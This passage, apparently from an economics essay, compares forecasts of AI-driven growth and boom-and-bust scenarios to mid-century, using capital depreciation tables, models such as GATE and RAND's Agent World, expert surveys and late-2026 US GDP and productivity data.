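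The telecoms crash followed a similar course. The Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and the telephone company WorldCom filed for what was then the largest American bankruptcy. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cables under the oceans, had once been worth more than $40 billion. After its bankruptcy, a buyer paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of it. The cables kept working and internet traffic kept growing. American output was about 5 percent higher in 2003 than in 2000, despite a recession in 2001.

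In both cases the capital was cheap to maintain once built, but AI chips need frequent replacement. The next table shows how much capital would remain if all investment stopped. It uses illustrative depreciation rates for track, fibre and buildings, and Erdil and Besiroglu's three-year life for chips.

| | Lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway track and earthworks | 2% | 90% | 82% |
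| Optical fibre | 4% | 82% | 66% |
| Data-centre buildings and power supply | 5% | 77% | 60% |
| AI chips | 33% | 13% | 2% |

If half the money went into chips and half into buildings and power, 45 percent of the capital would remain after five years, most of it buildings without working computers. Unlike the railway and telecoms crashes, an AI crash that stopped investment for several years could therefore cause a real fall in the industry's capital.

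That may be too pessimistic. Many chips become obsolete before they break, and an obsolete chip can still do useful work if electricity is cheap enough. Better software could also offset the loss. Trammell and Korinek find that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by about half each year. Over five years it would fall 32-fold, so the surviving 13 percent of chips could do about four times as much of today's AI work as the original stock. But a crash would probably also cut spending on software research, which would make this gain smaller.

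The debt matters as well. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but companies don't have to repay them. If borrowers default, however, lenders may stop lending to healthy companies, and investment then falls well beyond AI. This is partly why the 2008 recession was much worse than the one in 2001.

### Policies that would keep saving up

Several existing policies would stop working if wages disappeared. Australia requires employers to pay 12 percent of wages into retirement accounts. That produces saving worth 6 percent of national income if wages make up half of that income, but only 0.6 percent if wages make up 5 percent. A government could instead borrow less, which would leave more of rich people's savings to pay for machines, provided that firms wanted to build them.

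A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a whole country, is another source of saving. Suppose owners of capital receive 95 percent of national income and the fund owns a fifth of all capital. If the fund reinvests everything it earns, it saves 19 percent of national income by itself, close to the 20 percent that Jones and Tonetti assume. If it pays everything out to citizens who save 7 percent of what they receive, they save only 1.3 percent of national income from these payments.

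The fund's effect on national saving also depends on who is taxed to pay for it. Taking a dollar from people who would have saved 51 cents of it adds only 49 cents to national saving, compared with 93 cents if they would have saved 7 cents. A tax on the very rich is therefore a weak way to increase investment, even though it may be the fairest way to pay for the fund.

The fund also has to choose between paying dividends now and owning a larger share of capital later. If it pays out all its earnings while other owners increase their capital by 30 percent a year, its share of the country's capital drops from 20 percent to less than 2 percent in ten years. To keep its 20 percent, it would have to reinvest enough to grow as fast as the other owners.

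Governments could also give each citizen a stake in AI directly. If the stakes were equal, λ in Maresca's equation would be 0 and the race to own capital would end. People who expected a stake would save less beforehand, and some would sell theirs as soon as they received it unless the law stopped them, as Imas suggests. After AI arrived, the recipients would own capital, and national saving would depend on whether they saved like the Norwegians, the richest Americans, or the retired people in *Robots Are Us*.

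## Forecasts of output and capital to mid-century

Small differences in yearly growth become very large differences in output over 30 years. In the next table, each kind of model starts from the same economy, which produces 100 a year with capital worth 300, close to the American ratio of capital to output.

| | Output after 30 years | Capital after 30 years | Interest rate | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
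| Growth of 2% a year | 181 | 543 | 3% | 60% |
| Growth of 5% | 432 | 1,297 | 6% | 25% |
| Growth of 10% | 1,745 | 5,235 | 11% | 6% |
| Growth of 30% | 262,000 | 175,000 | 31% | Near zero |
| Falling wages (*Robots Are Us*) | Peaks at 108 around year 30, ends at 96 | Falls to 105 over about two centuries | Rises from 3.3% to 5.1% | Falls by about a fifth |
| Too few customers (Imas) | Drops to 37 and stays there | 152 | Falls as far as it can | 5% |
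| Growing drain on investment | 181, if output still grows by 2% a year | Peaks near 470 in year 23, then falls to 415 | Not in the model | Not in the model |

For the compounding paths, the interest rates come from a standard formula:

interest rate = discount rate + γ × growth of consumption per person

The table uses a discount rate of 1 percent and a γ of 1. The labour share starts at 60 percent, and workers' total pay grows by 2 percent a year however fast output grows. If pay kept up with output, the share would stay at 60 percent.

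Capital stays at three years of output in the table when growth is 10 percent or less, but it can't at 30 percent. The share of output that people have to invest is

investment share = (growth + depreciation) × capital/output

With 5 percent depreciation and capital worth three times annual output, people must invest 21 percent of output for 2 percent growth, 30 percent for 5 percent growth and 45 percent for 10 percent growth. Growth of 30 percent would take 105 percent of output, so extra saving alone can't produce it. Capital must also be much more productive. The table therefore uses Erdil and Besiroglu's artificial workers, which produce $1.50 a year per dollar of capital and lower the investment needed for 30 percent growth to 23 percent of output.

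In *Robots Are Us*, the boom peaks around year 30, so a forecast that stopped at mid-century would miss the whole decline. The decline is small compared with ordinary growth from other technological progress, which the model leaves out. An economy growing by 2 percent a year would make up a 4 percent loss in about two years, although people would still be poorer than they could have been.

If the risk of extinction were 1 percent a year, each of these paths would also have a 26 percent chance of ending within the 30 years.

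### From 0.1 to 30 percent

AI Frontiers compared forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade and found that they ranged from 0.1 to 30 percent. It puts the gap between the lowest and highest at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, which appears to be the total over ten years. In 2035 alone, American output would differ by about $290 trillion, more than nine times what the country produces now.

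Acemoglu's forecasts are at the low end. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes the midpoint of his GDP estimates, 1.25 percent over ten years, and converts it to 0.12 percent a year. AI Frontiers calls Korinek's highest scenario, 18 percent a year, 25 times Acemoglu's productivity estimate of 0.71 percent, but that estimate covers ten years, so the yearly rates differ by a factor of about 250.

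The forecasts differ partly because they assume different gains from AI on each task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses Acemoglu's method but replaces his average gain of 27 percent with 175 percent, which it projects from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It multiplies this gain by the 19.9 percent of tasks that AI can take on and by labour's 57 percent share of their cost. The result is 20 percent higher productivity after ten years, or growth of about 1.8 percent a year.

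A gain of 20 percent over the decade is too high for this method. Someone who becomes 2.75 times as productive can do a task at 64 percent lower cost. Hulten's theorem multiplies that saving by the affected tasks' share of GDP, which gives a gain of 7 percent. A gain of 20 percent would require tasks to be perfect substitutes for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of one, the gain would be about 12 percent.

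Forecasters also disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI. According to AI Frontiers, the OECD expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, because licensing, liability and regulation will slow adoption. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points, because it thinks investors will pay to overcome obstacles wherever AI is profitable.

Neither disagreement can account for the top of the range. If AI doubled every worker's productivity over ten years, it would add about 7 points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterward, whereas growth of 30 percent a year multiplies output almost 14-fold in a decade. Forecasts that high assume that AI systems join the workforce and that investment can increase their number. Some also assume that AI systems do the research.

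### Epoch's GATE model

The research institute Epoch AI released GATE, a model of the world economy, in March 2025. In the model, described in *GATE* (2025), investment buys chips and funds research into better chips and software. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" to do them. The extra output then funds further investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year so that a representative household benefits as much as possible from its consumption over time.

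*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's launch announcement, forecast economic growth of roughly 6 to 60 percent a year during automation, or 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3 percent. It also forecast that investment in computing would exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised that, under the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth reaches 23 percent in 2027. They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

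These rates depend on automation continuing to spread. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. At that elasticity, if machines do 30 percent of tasks for free and displaced workers move to the rest, output in the simple task model can rise only about 2.5-fold. Growing at 20 percent a year, it would reach that limit in five years.

GATE's investment path has already proved far too high as a forecast. The model's planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output, which is about 40 times the rough estimate of $610 billion for the largest data-centre companies in 2026. Accounting for investors' doubts and for the value of research that investors don't capture lowers the share only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, since workers earn about $50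 trillion a year and reaching full automation sooner would be worth a great deal.

Some of the gap probably comes from the model's assumptions. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE treats AI software as a perfect substitute for workers in every task, including those that need a robot. The model's planner also doesn't have to persuade lenders or consider who will receive the profits. GATE therefore shows how much investment would be worthwhile under its assumptions, rather than predicting how much people will invest. Potlogea and Ho themselves call growth of 23 percent in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they recommend the model for its general lessons rather than its numbers.

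### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares two futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In Agent World it can replace them, and the number of AI workers depends on the stock of computing equipment:

AI workers = χ × computing capital

Here χ is the number of full-time AI workers that one unit of computing capital can run. Society spends a fixed share of output on computing capital, whose price falls by 15 percent a year, so the same spending buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. In later years, χ can also rise as computing gets cheaper.

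Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. Growth averaged 5.8 percent a year in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World, barely above the 1.8 percent without AI. By 2045 Agent World's output was on average 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average a lot. At the median growth rates, 4.6 percent in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World, Agent World's output would be only about 65 percent larger.

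The result depends most on χ, which nobody has measured. Sytsma lets its starting value vary a thousandfold. The share of output that goes into computing, which ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent, is among the next most important factors. Growth was still accelerating in many runs when they ended. Where AI made up more than 90 percent of researchers, Agent World was growing at least 15 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045, so its 20-year average is a poor guide to the following decade.

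Sytsma assumes that AI is safe and that the transition costs nothing, and presents Agent World as an upper bound. The report also estimates that safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP for a country to choose Tool World until 2045, depending on how much people dislike risk.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy only to 2030, largely because they leave out robots. Their working paper from the Anthropic Institute, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The results depend on what share of tasks AI can help with, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces the worker.

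| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Return on capital after depreciation | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
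| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The paper discusses its capital figures too briefly. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of output, and the scenarios diverge over the 3.5 years from mid-2026, so each extra 1 percent of capital requires extra investment of about 1 percent of GDP a year. The modest scenario needs about 2 percent of GDP a year, roughly what the largest data-centre companies already spend. The substantial scenario needs 14 percent and the extreme one 56 percent, on top of the fifth of output that Americans normally invest.

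Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than past saving would allow, and argue that companies can raise money for computing equipment worldwide. But 56 percent of American GDP is about a seventh of world output, and other countries would want data centres too. The paper doesn't model saving decisions.

In a version of the extreme scenario where capital is harder to expand, GDP is 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent, and the average wage is 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher. Even this version needs extra investment of about a third of GDP each year. If saving falls short, workers lose more than the owners of capital do, because capital becomes scarcer and earns a higher return.

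The return on capital in the extreme scenario also looks low. The model gives 8.3 percent, while the formula for interest rates used above gives 16 percent when consumption grows by 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues plan to add a link between growth and the return on capital, which they say could raise the return substantially.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

Most people who forecast growth for a living, or who build AI, expect much less growth than these models allow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast average US GDP growth over the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050. They also gave forecasts for the same periods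 assuming "rapid" AI progress, meaning that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median forecast of yearly growth | To 2030 | To 2030, rapid AI | To 2050 | To 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

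The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. They thought that even if it happened, American output in 2050 would be only 25 percent larger than in their main forecast. Their most common reason was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

People disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they expected it at different times. More impressive AI systems may therefore change few minds until those systems affect output.

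There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these medians. Karger and colleagues invited almost 4,900 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The superforecasters earned that title mostly on geopolitical questions that were usually resolved within about a year. The forecasts also predate most of the AI progress of 2026. Finally, the forecasters were very uncertain. Under rapid progress, the typical economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be above 7 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be below 1 percent.

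Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask for them. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. They put the answers into their model, which gave median growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. The public in the earlier survey, asked directly about growth, said 2.4 percent. People may have become more optimistic between the surveys, but it seems more likely that they expect AI's abilities to translate into growth more slowly than in the model.

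### Forecasts that cannot show a fall

None of the three models above has a mechanism that could produce a lasting fall in output. In RAND's equations, population and knowledge only grow, and people always invest the same share of their income. GATE's planner is not subject to panics or credit shortages. Korinek and colleagues explicitly leave out catastrophes, business cycles, financial disruption and the possibility that unemployed workers spend less.

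These are reasonable simplifications for studying how much AI could add to growth. But they rule out a bust, so all 1,000 of RAND's simulations would keep growing even if a bust were certain in the real economy, and their growth is no evidence that one won't happen. *Robots Are Us* has the reverse limitation. It assumes that people save only from wages, and the decline it produces can't show that real wages or saving will fall.

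Surveys differ because respondents can give any number. Some economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues mentioned mass unemployment, social unrest or existential risk as possible drags on growth. But five-year averages can hide a severe slump. An economy that shrinks by 5 percent in one year and grows by 3 percent in each of the next four averages growth of about 1.3 percent a year. The survey had no question about the capital stock.

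A model that could produce either compounding growth or boom and bust would need saving that responds to wages and profits, customers who can run short of money, and AI work that can fail. A forecast of uninterrupted growth from such a model would be more informative, because the model could also have produced a bust.

### The economy in late 2026

American GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). This is how much GDP would grow over a year if the quarter's 1.1 percent growth continued. The annualised rate in the second quarter was 2.2 percent. New figures for software prices caused much of the upward revision to investment. The next official estimate is due on 23 December.

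The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that business spending on equipment grew at a 21.8 percent rate, and that business investment has grown at double-digit rates for three quarters in a row. These figures don't favour either compounding or boom-and-bust models, because a new American data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not it ever earns a profit. A boom that is about to fail therefore looks much the same at this stage as one that will last.

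Productivity is a better test, because building useless equipment doesn't raise it for long. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose at an annualised 3.6 percent in the third quarter but 2.1 percent over the year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

An improvement of 0.7 points is about the size of the gain from AI in the moderate forecasts. But the period it covers began three years before ChatGPT, and productivity growth has since slowed. Revised official figures, reported in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) in the Polish business newspaper Parkiet, put growth at 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. There is no sign yet of the acceleration required for the more dramatic forecasts to come true.

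These data can't show which of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios is correct, because all three start from the same position in mid-2026 and hardly diverge before 2028. But they make GATE's default path look even less likely, because world growth would have to rise from about 3 percent to 23 percent within a year.

There is also no sign so far of a shortage of customers. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) describes strong demand, rising inflation and expectations that the US Federal Reserve will raise interest rates in December. However, richer households, whose shares had gained value, contributed most to the growth in spending. AI shares have since fallen, and a deeper fall could reduce spending even if AI kept making workers more productive.

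AI could also speed up research inside AI companies well before it affects national statistics. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined this possibility. Such a speed-up would support only the first step of the argument for explosive growth, that AI can speed up its own development. The argument also requires better AI to raise output and the extra output to fund more AI.

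### Measurements that would tell the models apart

GDP is a poor early indicator because nearly every model predicts a boom first. Several other measurements should diverge sooner.

| | Growth compounds | Falling wages reduce saving | Too few customers | AI drains investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net investment as a share of output | Steady or rising | Falls with wages | Falls with sales | Falls even if people save as much as before |
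| Capital-output ratio | Depends on the cost of AI workers | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Interest rates | Rise with growth | Rise | Fall | Probably rise |
| Idle factories and chips | Few | Few | Many | Few |
| Losses from AI failures | Small share of output | Small share of output | Small share of output | Grow faster than output |

Net investment can fall to zero even while total investment stays at a record high. Suppose companies buy $300 billion of chips every year and each chip lasts three years. The stock of chips grows for three years, and after that every new chip replaces an old one.

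The capital-output ratio would help distinguish the compounding models. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fastest-growing economy, it falls from 3.5 to about 0.7, because cheap artificial workers produce a lot with little capital. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, it rises to about 4.1, because machines replace workers but can't easily make up for a shortage of human work. The ratio also falls in *Robots Are Us*, so a fall isn't good news by itself. It means capital has become more productive if output is growing rapidly, but probably means capital is running short if output is stagnant and interest rates are rising.

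In Imas's slump the ratio jumps from 3 to about 8, because the machines are still there but their output has few buyers. Companies would notice before statisticians, as data centres stood partly idle and chip rental prices fell faster than better technology could explain.

Losses from AI failures are the hardest to measure. Statisticians estimate the capital stock mostly by adding up what companies spend, so software that nobody can use may count as capital for years. Losses equal to 1 percent of American output would be about $300 billion a year. Insurance claims and incident reports would reveal some of these losses, but auditors would also have to check random samples of finished AI work to find faults that nobody had noticed. As in the earlier example of a growing drain, the trend in losses would matter more than their level.

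The share of tasks that AI affects should distinguish the Anthropic Institute's scenarios before GDP does. By the paper's formulas, AI affected about 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. At the start of 2028, the figure should be about 2 percent in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. Surveys of firms could probably detect a difference that large if they measured how much of the work AI does, not just whether the firm uses it.

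To measure AI's effect on research, AI Frontiers suggests tracking patents per dollar of research spending, the time from starting a project to filing a patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. If AI is removing the limit set by the number of human researchers, scientific results should begin to grow with computing power instead. In May 2026 it reported no such change in the figures for science as a whole, although AI had greatly sped up some work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.
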